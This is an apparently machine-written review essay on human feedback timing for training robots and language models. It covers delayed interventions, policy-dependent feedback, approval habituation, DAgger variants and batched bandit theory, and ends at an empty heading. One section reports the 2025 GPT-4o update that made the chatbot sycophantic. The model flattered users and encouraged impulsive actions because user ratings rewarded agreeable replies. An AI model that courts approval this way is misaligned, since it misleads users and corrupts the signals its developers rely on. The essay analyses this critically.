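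Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much a supervisor's delays in intervening worsen the performance of a simulated humanoid robot. A program acted as the supervisor because the humanoid is too difficult for people to control. With the same amount of training data each time, the robot earned an average reward of 4,165 when the supervisor's delays were short, 3,714 when they were average and 3,343 when they were long.

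People who supervised simulated cars in the same project also sometimes failed to react in time. Some saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see if it would correct itself, and some took control when a crash was already unavoidable.

Zhu and colleagues tried two ways to compensate for late takeovers. Treating the 30 steps before each takeover as bad worked poorly, presumably because many of those steps were fine. They got better results by asking the supervisor how late she had been, on a scale from 1 (the car had made a minor mistake) to 4 (the car had crashed, or she could no longer prevent a crash).

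The method uses these answers to rank stretches of driving. Suppose one inattentive supervisor steps in only when the car is about to crash, while another watches for minor mistakes. A stretch in which the first supervisor stepped in must have been worse than one in which the second did not. But if the first supervisor did nothing, we learn very little about that stretch, since the car could have made several mistakes without her reacting.

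On a simulated highway, cars trained this way failed in 34% of runs, for example by colliding or leaving the road, while cars trained only to imitate the takeovers failed in 85%. Part of the improvement came from extra unsupervised driving, and without it the failure rate was 50%. The rate was 58% when the researchers replaced the supervisors' answers with cruder estimates of how late they were. The method helped much less at a simulated intersection, where it reduced failures from 45% to 40% of runs.

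Zhu and colleagues note that a developer can wait until all the data is collected before asking supervisors how late their judgements were. This amounts to a small periodic review of the live labels.

Another remedy is to show the supervisor what the robot is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that draws the next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the space around a real robot arm, so that they can see a mistake coming and take over before it happens. They compared corrections made with this preview to those made by watching the robot without it.

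The study also compared two ways of using the corrections. Imitation uses only what the operator did, while comparison training pairs that with the plan she rejected. The table shows how often the trained robot completed each task.

| Task | Comparison, no preview | Comparison, preview | Imitation, no preview | Imitation, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 48% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
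| Fold a towel | 36% | 68% | 48% | 40% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 52% | 24% | 28% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 16% | 40% | 20% | 36% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 attempts, so 24% is 6 successes and 52% is 13. Over all four tasks, the preview raised successes from 31 to 54 out of 100 with comparison training, but only from 37 to 40 with imitation. Judging earlier helped mainly when the training program also learned which plan the operator had rejected.

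Corrections made without the preview often begin after an error, so they include movements that repair it. Robots trained on these corrections made about ten times as many needless recovery movements as robots trained on corrections made with the preview.

When Jiang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of corrections, imitation worked better than with either kind alone, but the success rate of comparison training dropped to between 0% and 20%. This difference is hard to explain. Each condition relied on just five runs of corrections, so some of the differences may reflect how those runs went. The experiment supports using previews for one way of training, on a robot whose next movements the software can display.

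### Judging against what the system usually does

TAMER is built on the assumption that a trainer will give the same action the same feedback however skilled the system has become. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The bad dog walked straight across the green squares, the alright dog avoided them but took a roundabout route, and the good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

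The dogs weren't learning. Each behaved as described for two rounds and then took the roundabout route in the third, so all the workers judged the same first step. They rated it on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

| The dog so far | Average score for the same step | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the bad dog for taking the roundabout route because it was an improvement for that dog. They tended to scold the other dogs for the same step. The scores for the alright and good dogs didn't differ significantly.

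This is *policy-dependent feedback*, a judgement of an action relative to what the system currently does. COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the current policy would do

If crossing the green squares is worth 0, the roundabout route 6 and the shortest clean route 10, then the roundabout route has an advantage of 6 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −4 for the good one. The formula gets the sign right for the bad and good dogs, but it predicts a score of about 0 for the alright dog, which got −18. People may have lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving. The advantage therefore only roughly describes how people give feedback.

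Training that takes such feedback at face value can make a system unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rapid rewards that added up to a large total. They also trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

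To see why, suppose the reward model predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A single reward of 1 is well below 5, so training lowers the prediction for staying. Once it falls below 3, the robot drives off. The trainer meant the reward as approval, but it had the effect of a penalty. Under COACH, any positive reward makes an action more likely, so this doesn't happen. The researchers designed the scenario to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem would occur with ordinary trainers.

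Trainers also give less feedback as training goes on, according to earlier studies that MacGlashan and colleagues cite. They may get tired, or they may see no need to keep praising something the system now does reliably. The dog experiment makes the second explanation more plausible, since it shows people judging relative to past behaviour in a task too short to tire them. If standards rise with skill, feedback should also become less positive for the same behaviour, but the experiment doesn't measure this within a session because each worker met only one kind of dog.

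Either change is a problem for stored labels. Praising the bad dog's detour was useful while the dog was performing badly. Months later, a reward model trained on that praise would score a detour above a system's usual shortcut, unless the training data also recorded how well the system was performing when the praise was given.

Periodic review doesn't automatically prevent this, because the robot's owner still has expectations on Sunday. But if she watches shuffled recordings from several versions of the robot without knowing which version she is watching, her standard can't rise with the robot's skill. A live observer always knows roughly how well the system has been doing.

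### Turning scores into comparisons

More recent work tries to correct live scores after people have given them. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) assume that a trainer's standard changes slowly, so that two scores given within a few seconds of each other are comparable even if scores given several minutes apart are not.

Suppose that early in training the owner gives the robot 0.2 for careless jobs and 0.6 for careful ones. Later she expects more, and gives −0.3 for careless jobs and 0.1 for careful ones. Because the robot has improved, most of the careless jobs come from the early period and most of the careful ones from the late period. The raw scores therefore include many careless jobs at 0.2 and many careful ones at 0.1, and a reward model fitted to them could learn to rate careless work higher. When jobs are compared only with others from the same period, the careful job always has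 the higher score.

Ji and Chen used scores that 50 people had given in the *GUIDE* project while watching programs learn three video games, for five or ten minutes per game. They took each five-second run of ten scores and compared every score with every other, which produced 45 comparisons. They counted differences smaller than 5% of the scale as ties. Because the 45 comparisons come from ten judgements, they contain much less information than 45 separate answers would.

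To show that people's standards drift, Ji and Chen point to clips that look nearly the same but got very different scores at different times. Random noise or reaction lag could also have caused this inconsistency. Better evidence is that the trained programs did worse when the researchers compared scores from across the whole session instead of within five seconds.

For the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests, comparisons produced better programs than raw scores in all three games. Across all 50 people, comparisons did slightly worse than raw scores in one game, a treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person and had the models vote on every comparison. Voting gave the best results in both groups, and in two of the games it beat rewards that experts had designed by hand.

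Like averaging, voting reduces the effect of individual lapses but not of shared errors. If nearly everyone presses half a second late, the models' outputs will agree but still assign credit to the wrong moment.

### Approving without looking

Live feedback interrupts the person giving it. Suppose a robot asks its owner for permission before each action, and the developer uses her answers as labels. After approving fifty requests in a row, she may approve the next one without reading it. This is *habituation*, a weakening response to something that happens repeatedly.

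An invented example shows how reliable the owner's approvals then are. Suppose 5 out of every 100 requests are for bad actions. Of the requests she reads, the owner rejects nine out of ten bad ones and approves all the good ones. She also approves every request she doesn't read.

| Measure | She reads every request | She reads one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per 100 requests | 95.5 | 99.1 |
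| Chance that an approved action is bad | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Rejections per 100 requests | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a rejected action is bad | 100% | 100% |

Before the owner answers, an action has a 5% chance of being bad. An approval from the attentive owner cuts this to 0.5%, but one from the habituated owner only cuts it to 4.1%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. The habituated owner's rejections are as reliable as before, but she makes far fewer of them. A training program that treats approvals and rejections as equally informative will give her approvals far too much weight.

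A developer can't detect this problem from the approval rate alone. The rate rises from 95.5% to 99.1% when the owner stops reading the requests, but it would also rise if the robot stopped making mistakes. The developer could tell the two cases apart by occasionally inserting a harmless request that the owner ought to reject. Recording how quickly she answers would also help, because she can hardly have judged a request that she approved in less time than it takes to read.

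This problem may get worse as systems improve. Zhu and colleagues suggest that as a policy gets better, supervisors trust it more to recover from small errors and so intervene later. As mistakes become rarer, the owner also has less reason to keep reading and is more likely to miss those that remain.

People may also stop giving feedback. When Arakawa and colleagues made their simulated observer leave after 30 rounds, the program that learned only from feedback stopped improving, while the one that also learned from the game's rewards kept improving. The human trainers described so far worked in short sessions, such as fifteen minutes for Bowling with Deep TAMER and five or ten minutes per game in *Pref-GUIDE*. Labels from a few minutes of concentrated watching are probably better than those from an owner who has been answering requests all week.

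Live requests arrive when the robot needs an answer, possibly while its owner is cooking. With a scheduled review, she can choose a time when she has nothing else to do, and a developer can limit how many cases she sees. People can still click through a list of recordings just as mindlessly as they answer live requests.

### The chatbot that pleased its users

A user who rates a chatbot's reply within seconds may give a misleading label even when paying full attention. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made its replies noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too focused on pleasing the user. They flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

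According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training already combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer ranks higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering one ranks higher, 15 to 13, if the two scores are added.

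| Weight on the main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The honest answer scores higher on the main signal in both rows. The flattering answer scores higher overall once user ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though no rating has changed.

OpenAI's tests didn't stop it from releasing the flattering model. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did a small user trial, which relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If users like flattery, a trial that counts their ratings will reward it just as training did. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called that decision wrong.

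OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That fits the shopping chatbot experiment, where bad purchases did not show up in ratings collected before customers knew the outcome. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment. It also named other possible contributors, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, and published no experiment separating their effects.

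We therefore can't conclude from this episode that the ratings misled OpenAI because they came quickly. They also came from people judging replies to their own questions, often about themselves, and someone who enjoys being flattered may still enjoy it days later. The testers who noticed a problem were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written standards for the model's behavior and had spent significant time with the model. Any of these differences could explain why they noticed a problem that didn't show up in the users' ratings.

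## Which labels produced the better trained system?

Most of the evidence so far concerns the labels themselves, but a developer cares more about the system trained on them. Very few studies have trained one system on live labels and another on later ones. The shopping chatbot experiment came close, but a language model gave its training labels, and the researchers varied what the judge knew about the outcome. Two other studies used labels from people, one to train a system to recognise everyday activities and the other to teach a robot arm.

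### A watch button, an app and a diary

Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven (2023), in *A Matter of Annotation*, had 11 people wear a smartwatch that recorded their wrist movements for eight or nine hours a day over two weeks. They labelled every activity that lasted more than ten minutes, in several ways at once:

- They pressed a button on the watch when an activity started and again when it ended.
- They ran a timer in the fitness app Strava.
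- They wrote a diary in the evening, about two hours after the recording stopped.
- In the second week, they also marked activities on a plot of that day's sensor data, mostly with the diary as a reminder.

People labelled live with the button and the app, and from memory with the diary. With the plot, they could judge partly from a record. The labels only name an activity, such as walking or cooking, so the study can show how well people remember what happened and when, but not whether their standards change.

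The researchers then trained neural networks to recognise the activities from the sensor data, and measured performance by the *F1 score*. It combines precision, the share of a network's "walking" answers that the labels confirm, with recall, the share of labelled walking that the network finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Labelling method | Missing labels, week 1 | Missing labels, week 2 | F1, week 1 | F1, week 2 |
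|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch button | 41% | 49% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| App | 43% | 57% | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| Diary | 4% | 8% | 83.0% | 82.1% |
| Diary and plot | – | 8% | – | 89.0% |

The paper's figures aren't fully consistent. The individual values for the button in the first week average 48%, not 41%, and the text gives 46% for the app. Either way, the diary was far more complete.

Some app labels were missing because four people worried about their privacy and used the app only occasionally or refused to use it. The other seven were willing to use the app but did so less over time, with about 13% of their app labels missing in the first week and 37% in the second.

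The live labels had more accurate times. In their diaries, people usually got the length of an activity right but rounded the start and end to the nearest five or ten minutes. If someone walks from 14:04 to 14:24 but writes down 14:00 to 14:20, the first four of the twenty minutes labelled as walking are wrong, and the last four minutes of the walk have no label. This is the credit assignment problem again, with an error of minutes instead of fractions of a second.

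Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven trained networks for six of the 11 people. They trained each network on six days of one person's labels of one kind and tested it on the remaining day of that week, using each day in turn as the test. Networks trained on the button labels scored higher than those trained on the diary labels in 11 of 12 comparisons. The app's average was low in the first week because one person's network scored 60%, while the other five averaged 90%.

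### What the scores measure

Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven don't say whose labels they used for the test day. The design suggests that they tested each network on the same kind of labels it was trained on. If so, the score measures how consistent the labels were, not how well they matched what people did. If someone never presses the button while cooking, the network learns to treat cooking as no activity, and its failure to detect cooking is scored as correct because the test labels have the same gap.

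Missing labels could have raised the scores. In the first week, about 95% of the data had no activity label from the button, compared with 83% from the diary. Part of this gap comes from desk work, which apparently only two people labelled, neither of them among the six. Without desk work, the diary's figure is 89%. A network that always predicted "no activity" would still match the button labels about 6 percentage points more often than the diary labels. The researchers attribute the high scores to the large share of unlabelled data. The live labels scored at most 8 points higher than the diary labels, which is weak evidence that they trained a better system.

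The sensor data provide a better check. Walking produces a regular pattern, and in the examples the researchers plotted, the live labels fit it better than the diary did. People's evening labels also moved closer to their live ones when they could see the plotted sensor data. Average agreement between the two rose from 0.39 to 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting days when someone didn't use the button as 0 lowered both averages.

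Networks trained on labels made with the help of the plot scored 89.0%, about 7 points more than those trained on the diary alone and roughly the same as those trained on live labels. In the abstract, Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven say the plot improved scores by up to 8%, within a range of 82.1% to 90.4%. But 90.4% is the score for the button in the first week, before anyone had seen the plot, and in the results section they describe the 8% as the advantage of live labels over the diary.

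Comparing the diary with the plot is also fairer than comparing it with the button. With desk work excluded, the diary and the plot each left between 88% and 89% of the second week's data unlabelled, so missing labels can't explain the plot's advantage. People gave both kinds of label in the evening, hours after the activity. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from relying on memory, and having a record to consult removed most of it.

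The plot helped most when people could read it. Three of the six were used to working with sensor data, and their average score rose from 83% with the diary to 92% with the plot. The average for the other three rose from 81% to 86%, but one person's score fell from 94% to 86%. A video of a robot is much easier to read than a plot of wrist movements, so a weekly reviewer should have less trouble.

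Participants used all the methods in parallel, so pressing the button during the day may have helped them write the diary in the evening. People who rely on a diary alone might do worse. The button labels also depended on the other methods, because a button press records only a time and the researchers had to take the name of the activity from the other labels.

### Steering a robot or correcting its video

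It is easier to name an activity than to correct a robot by saying what it should have done. These corrections are most useful for training a robot that learns by imitation, because demonstrations alone seldom show it how to recover from its own mistakes.

Suppose a robot makes a wrong move in 1% of steps and, because nobody has shown it how to recover, gets every later step wrong too. On average, it will get about 4 steps wrong in a 30-step task and about 15 in a 60-step task. If it could recover immediately, it would average 0.3 and 0.6 wrong steps.

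A method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, tackles this in a loop. The robot runs its current policy, a person says what it should have done in each situation it encountered, and the robot retrains on all the labels collected so far. If the person gives these corrections afterwards, from a video, DAgger is a form of periodic review.

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared ordinary demonstrations with corrections to videos of the robot's own runs. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 live demonstrations, steering the arm with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and corrected videos of 40 of the robot's runs, with the order of these two tasks balanced across students.

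The researchers trained one policy on each student's 60 live demonstrations and another on the 20 demonstrations plus 40 corrected runs. They tested every policy on 30 new arrangements of the objects. The policies trained only on live demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on corrections about 40%.

A run counted as a success if the centre of at least one object ended up 10 cm or more from the centres of all the others. Unlike the scores for the activity networks, this measure doesn't depend on anyone's labels. The gap may understate the problem with the corrections, because a third of the training runs in the corrections group were also live demonstrations.

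But the two kinds of label differed in much more than timing:

| Difference | Live demonstration | Later correction |
|---|---|---|
| Input device | Game controller | Mouse |
| Speed of the robot's movements | Normal | Half speed, on video |
| Effect of the person's command | Visible immediately | Never visible |
| Situations labelled | Those the person steered into | Those the robot got into |

The students had a video to work from, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. They may have struggled because they were using a mouse and had to guess what each command would do. A person steering the arm can see it turn too far and ease off.

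Laskey and colleagues looked into this by having five of the students steer the arm and then try to reproduce their own commands in the video interface. The two sets of commands correlated at 0.60 for rotating the arm but only 0.22 for extending it. Differences between situations can't explain the mismatch, because the situations were identical. But nobody steered through the same situations twice, so we don't know how consistent a person's live commands would have been.

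The input device could also be responsible. In *BORA* (2026), an operator corrected a robot hand's twisting movement live. The correction succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts when the robot's fingers copied the operator's directly, and in all 20 when software translated the intended rotation into finger movements that suited the robot.

Laskey and colleagues also ran simulations in which they replaced the students with a program that always knew the right move and had it teach robots to cross 100 small grids. With a flexible enough model, correcting the robots' own runs worked as well as giving demonstrations, even when the researchers added random errors to the labels. This suggests that the gap came from people's difficulty in giving corrections.

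In another simulation, however, the situations the robot got into caused the harm. Its own mistakes took it into a region where it was four times as heavy, and its simple policy couldn't handle both weights. The demonstrations never entered that region. The students' robot also wandered into positions that required reversing or sharp turns, and it had only 60 runs to learn from.

### Late corrections with live controls

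*VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026) lets people correct a failed run after it ends and still see the effects of their corrections. A simulated robot arm with a dexterous hand runs unsupervised. An operator then watches short clips from the failed run in a virtual-reality headset and picks the moment that most needs correcting. The simulator returns to that moment, and the operator takes control and finishes the task with their own hand movements.

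The table compares policies trained on 150 ordinary demonstrations with policies trained on 50 demonstrations plus 100 of these later corrections. The harder versions vary more in where the objects and the hand start.

| Task | 150 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations, 100 later corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pan on a burner | 50% | 72% |
| Same task, harder version | 30% | 36% |
| Open a drawer | 93% | 97% |
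| Same task, harder version | 79% | 86% |
| Turn a valve | 98% | 97% |
| Same task, harder version | 84% | 92% |

Like Laskey and colleagues, Zurbrügg and colleagues compared live demonstrations with a mixture that included later corrections, but here the mixture did better in five of the six comparisons. It probably helped that operators could see the effect of a correction and used the same controls for both kinds of label. But the tasks and the learning model also differed, and the operators corrected only failed runs. They also chose which moments to correct, whereas DAgger requires a label at every step.

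The result shows that a correction isn't worse just because it comes after the run has ended. But such a correction is harder to apply outside a simulator, because the household robot's owner can't return her kitchen to how it was on Tuesday and take over just before the robot reaches for the high shelf.

None of this is strong evidence about scores and comparisons. A reviewer who only has to say which of two recordings shows the safer stacking doesn't need to work out a steering command, which was the students' main difficulty.

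### Taking over during the run

Robotics researchers mostly responded to the trouble with corrections by giving the supervisor control of the robot. In the original DAgger, a weighted random choice determines at each step whether the robot carries out the person's action or its own. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this spoils the labels, because the controls seem to lag and people who feel they have lost authority over a vehicle tend to overcorrect.

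In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person decides when to take control and when to give it back, and only her actions in between become labels.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, while the HG-DAgger policy had no road departures or collisions. The researchers caution that they had too little data from the car to draw firm conclusions. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the person was in control less of the time.

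This work supports giving people uninterrupted control. People often cite it in favour of live correction, but it doesn't test timing, because the DAgger labels in the experiment were live as well.

Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where people can't spot danger and react quickly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an alternative in which the robot requests help. The supervisor then doesn't have to watch constantly, but this works only if the robot can accurately estimate when it needs help.

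Even people in full control give noisy corrections. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, over about 2,000 runs. They tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled. The researchers used a reference measure of action quality to compare each human action with the one the robot would have taken. The human action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections, where 50% would mean no better than the robot. *Q-OIL* therefore recommends using takeovers as soft guidance instead of copying them exactly.

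Ordinary demonstrations also contain mistakes. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) try to correct for them by letting the robot learn from nearby actions that the person may have meant. *MILE* (2025) describes a method that also models when people decide to take over, and the method's success depends on how well it predicts those decisions. In its user study, people were in control 30% to 40% of the time.

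### Relabelling old runs

With takeovers, most of what the robot does gets no human label. One way to use this unlabelled behaviour is to assume that the robot was right whenever nobody intervened. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) tested this assumption on five simulated tasks, with a program as the teacher. When the robot collected its data as it learned, training it to imitate all the actions it took without intervention lowered its success on every task, which suggests that a lack of intervention should not be treated as approval. On an assembly task, success fell from 94% to 65%.

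The researchers' own method, SeRA, uses later versions of the policy to relabel the old runs, without further human review. These versions have learned from more corrections, so they may choose better actions in the same situations than the robot did at the time.

SeRA uses two safeguards against bad relabels. It accepts a relabel only if at least ten later versions of the policy are available and their predictions nearly agree. It also lets the robot learn any action that is no further from the relabel than the robot's original action was. For example, if the robot moved its gripper 4 cm to the left and the relabel is 1 cm to the left, the robot may learn any movement from 4 cm left to 2 cm right.

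The table shows success rates on four of the tasks, using a fixed set of old runs. PushT involves pushing a T-shaped block, and the other three involve lifting objects or fitting them together.

| Training | PushT | Square | TwoArmLift | ThreePiece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 87.5% | 93.3% | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| With relabels and both safeguards | 92.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| With relabels, but no agreement check | 84.5% | 31.4% | 26.7% | 9.5% |
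| With relabels copied almost exactly | 78.1% | 59.4% | 94.1% | 36.3% |

Without the agreement check, relabelling was worse than not relabelling on all four tasks, and on ThreePiece it nearly destroyed a working policy. A likely reason is that a wrong relabel trains the next version of the policy, which then produces more relabels with the same error.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot that had to pick two tomatoes and put them in a bowl, with corrections from a person. The robot succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with relabels and in 12 without them. It succeeded in 8 with the method they had started from, which discards partly corrected stretches.

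Like agreement between human reviewers, the agreement check can't detect an error that every version makes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A person reviewing old runs could catch such an error because she has knowledge that the policy lacks. The experiment therefore shows that careless relabelling can be harmful, but not how good late human labels would be.

### The missing test in language models

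No published experiment seems to have trained a language model or a software agent on people's live labels and compared the result with training on later labels from the same people. Recent studies are similar but vary something other than the timing of the labels.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares feedback written in a user's casual style with feedback written in a professional reviewer's precise style. A model trained on the user style scored 32.8% on a set of mathematics tests, 2.5 points lower than with the reviewer style but 5.8 points higher than before training. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote both kinds of feedback in a single response, so they differed only in style and detail.

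*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studies the live feedback that real users give a chatbot during a conversation. The researchers call this feedback "noisy as a learning signal" in the title. Some messages are hard to turn into a label, such as one that praises the answer and then asks the chatbot to continue from step 17 because it stopped too early. The researchers had no later judgements from the same users, so they couldn't tell whether waiting would have made the feedback clearer.

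In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled attempts at social influence in text before and after gaining practice. Models performed slightly better with the later labels. A language model given 30 labelled examples in its prompt scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The advantage was smaller for a model fine-tuned on 149 examples.

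This improvement came from experience rather than delay, but it could mislead a developer who switches from live feedback to periodic review halfway through a project. The reviewers would be more practised by then, so their reviews could look better than the live feedback even if the change in timing did some harm.

A chatbot developer could test the effect of timing directly. Users would rate some replies as they arrive and others a week later from the transcript, using the same buttons and without being told what happened in between. Randomly choosing which replies to rate later would keep the two sets comparable, and having users rate each reply only once would stop them from repeating a score they remember. The developer would then train a separate reward model on each set and use each model to train a chatbot. To compare the two chatbots, the developer would need a measure that doesn't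 come from the ratings, such as whether the answers are correct.

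## What does the learner lose while it waits for the next review?

Suppose the robot's owner labels recordings every Sunday and makes none of the errors described so far. Waiting until Sunday can still cause problems. If the robot has a bad habit, it keeps the habit for the rest of the week. If the developer updates the robot on Wednesday, some of Sunday's labels will be stale, because they describe things the robot has mostly stopped doing.

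### How much an old label is worth

Suppose the robot put dishes on the high shelf in 80% of its jobs and on the low shelf in the rest. The owner labels 100 of these jobs, 80 high-shelf and 20 low-shelf. Then an update changes the robot's behavior, and the new version uses the high shelf in only 20% of its jobs. The developer wants to know how good the new version's work is on average.

A plain average of the old labels would mostly reflect the high shelf. To correct for this, the developer can weight each label:

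weight = how often the new version makes this choice / how often the old version made it

A high-shelf label gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and a low-shelf label gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighted average has no bias, but it rests mainly on 20 labels and so is less precise. The *effective sample size* is the number of fresh labels that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

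The weights add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 100, and their squares add up to 80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4² = 325. The effective sample size is therefore 100² / 325, or about 31. All 100 labels are still accurate, but for this purpose they are only as useful as about 31 fresh ones.

| New version's use of the high shelf | What the 100 old labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 100 |
| 60% | 80 |
| 40% | 50 |
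| 20% | 31 |
| 0% | 20 |

The formula assumes that labels are equally noisy for both shelves. Scoring the shelves separately and then combining the two scores doesn't avoid the loss. If each label has random noise of 10 points, the average has a typical error of 1.8 points with either method, compared with 1.0 for 100 fresh labels.

The loss multiplies when one label covers several choices. If each job involves three independent choices like this one and the update reverses all of them, 100 labels on whole jobs are worth about 3. A language model chooses its reply a word or so at a time, so small changes in each choice can leave little overlap between old and new replies. A reward model reduces the loss because it can apply what it learned from one reply to a similar one.

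If the developer only wants to know which shelf is better, the old labels are as good as new ones, since either version provides 80 labels on one shelf and 20 on the other. Old labels don't help when the new version does something the old one never did, such as stacking dishes on top of the fridge, because there are no labels for that behavior to reweight. DAgger can fill such gaps by having people correct the robot's own runs after each round of training.

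### When the options stay the same

Theorists use *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, to study what a learner loses by waiting. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options with uncertain rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Its *regret* is how much less reward it collects in total than if it had always picked the best option.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay can add to regret. If each option's average payoff never changes, a suitable learner satisfies:

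regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × most labels outstanding)

An option's gap is how much worse it is, on average, than the best option. The last term is the largest number of decisions on that option waiting for a label at once.

For example, suppose the robot can use two cupboards, one worth 60 points per job and the other 50. It does 40 jobs a week, so with weekly review it never waits for more than 40 labels at a time. The delay then adds at most 10 × 40 = 400 points of regret, which is what the robot would lose by using the worse cupboard for a whole week. This limit stays the same however long the robot works, so over a year it averages at most about 0.2 points per job.

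The penalty stays small because all labels on the same cupboard are equally useful. Joulani and colleagues' method keeps a queue of labels for each option and uses them in whatever order they arrive.

This doesn't work if payoffs can change arbitrarily, because an old label may describe a payoff that no longer applies. For that case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy receives its last label before it has to choose again. With 40 labels outstanding, this takes 41 copies, and each learns from only a small share of the decisions. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of decisions, as it often does, the limit on regret is √41 (about 6.4) times as high as without delay. The gap between the two limits keeps growing as the robot works. Joulani and colleagues could rule out a better method only where the learner sees the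 payoffs of all the options.

### A few reviews go a long way

Periodic reviews also deliver labels in batches. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues analysed this setting for two options in *Batched bandit problems* (2015), and Gao, Han and colleagues extended the results to any number of options in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019). Their learner tries all the remaining options equally often during a batch. When the labels arrive, it drops any option whose average is clearly below the best. In the last batch, it uses only the option with the best average.

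With T decisions and M batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as T to the power 1 / (2 − 2^(1 − M)). The table gives this value for 10,000 decisions.

| Batches | Power of T | Regret compared with a label after every decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 times |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.2 times |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 1 |

These figures leave out constants and some slowly growing factors, so they show the pattern rather than exactly how much the learner loses. Most of the benefit comes from the first few batches.

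The batches must differ greatly in length, however. With three batches, the first ends after about 190 decisions, the second after about 2,700, and the third runs to the end. The early batches are short so that the learner doesn't spend long on poor options. By the last batch, any mistake it could still be making is small. Gao and colleagues also show that choosing the review dates in response to earlier results is hardly better than fixing them in advance.

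When some options are clearly worse than others, regret can fall well below the worst case, but getting there takes more batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) reports that a number of batches proportional to the logarithm of T is enough. For the robot's 2,080 jobs a year, that logarithm is about 8, so 52 weekly reviews look like plenty.

### Why a changing system is harder

All this depends mainly on the payoffs staying fixed. If an update gives the robot a better grip, a shelf that was worth 50 points might become worth 65. A learner that stopped trying that shelf in January would never detect the change.

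The labels also have to be right on average. If the owner consistently scores the better cupboard too low, the learner will stop choosing it, and more frequent reviews would only make it stop sooner.

The delay also cannot depend on the result. If an owner labels accidents the same evening and everything else on Sunday, the robot's first few labels each week will make it look worse than it is. Finally, the list of options has to be complete from the start, but a language model in training keeps producing new replies.

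The encouraging results therefore apply to a system that chooses among a few finished options, such as three greetings for a chatbot. The result for arbitrarily changing payoffs is probably too pessimistic for a robot in training, since updates don't usually change its abilities in the most damaging way possible. Most systems fall somewhere between these two cases, but the theory doesn't determine where.

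### Weekly rounds in language-model training

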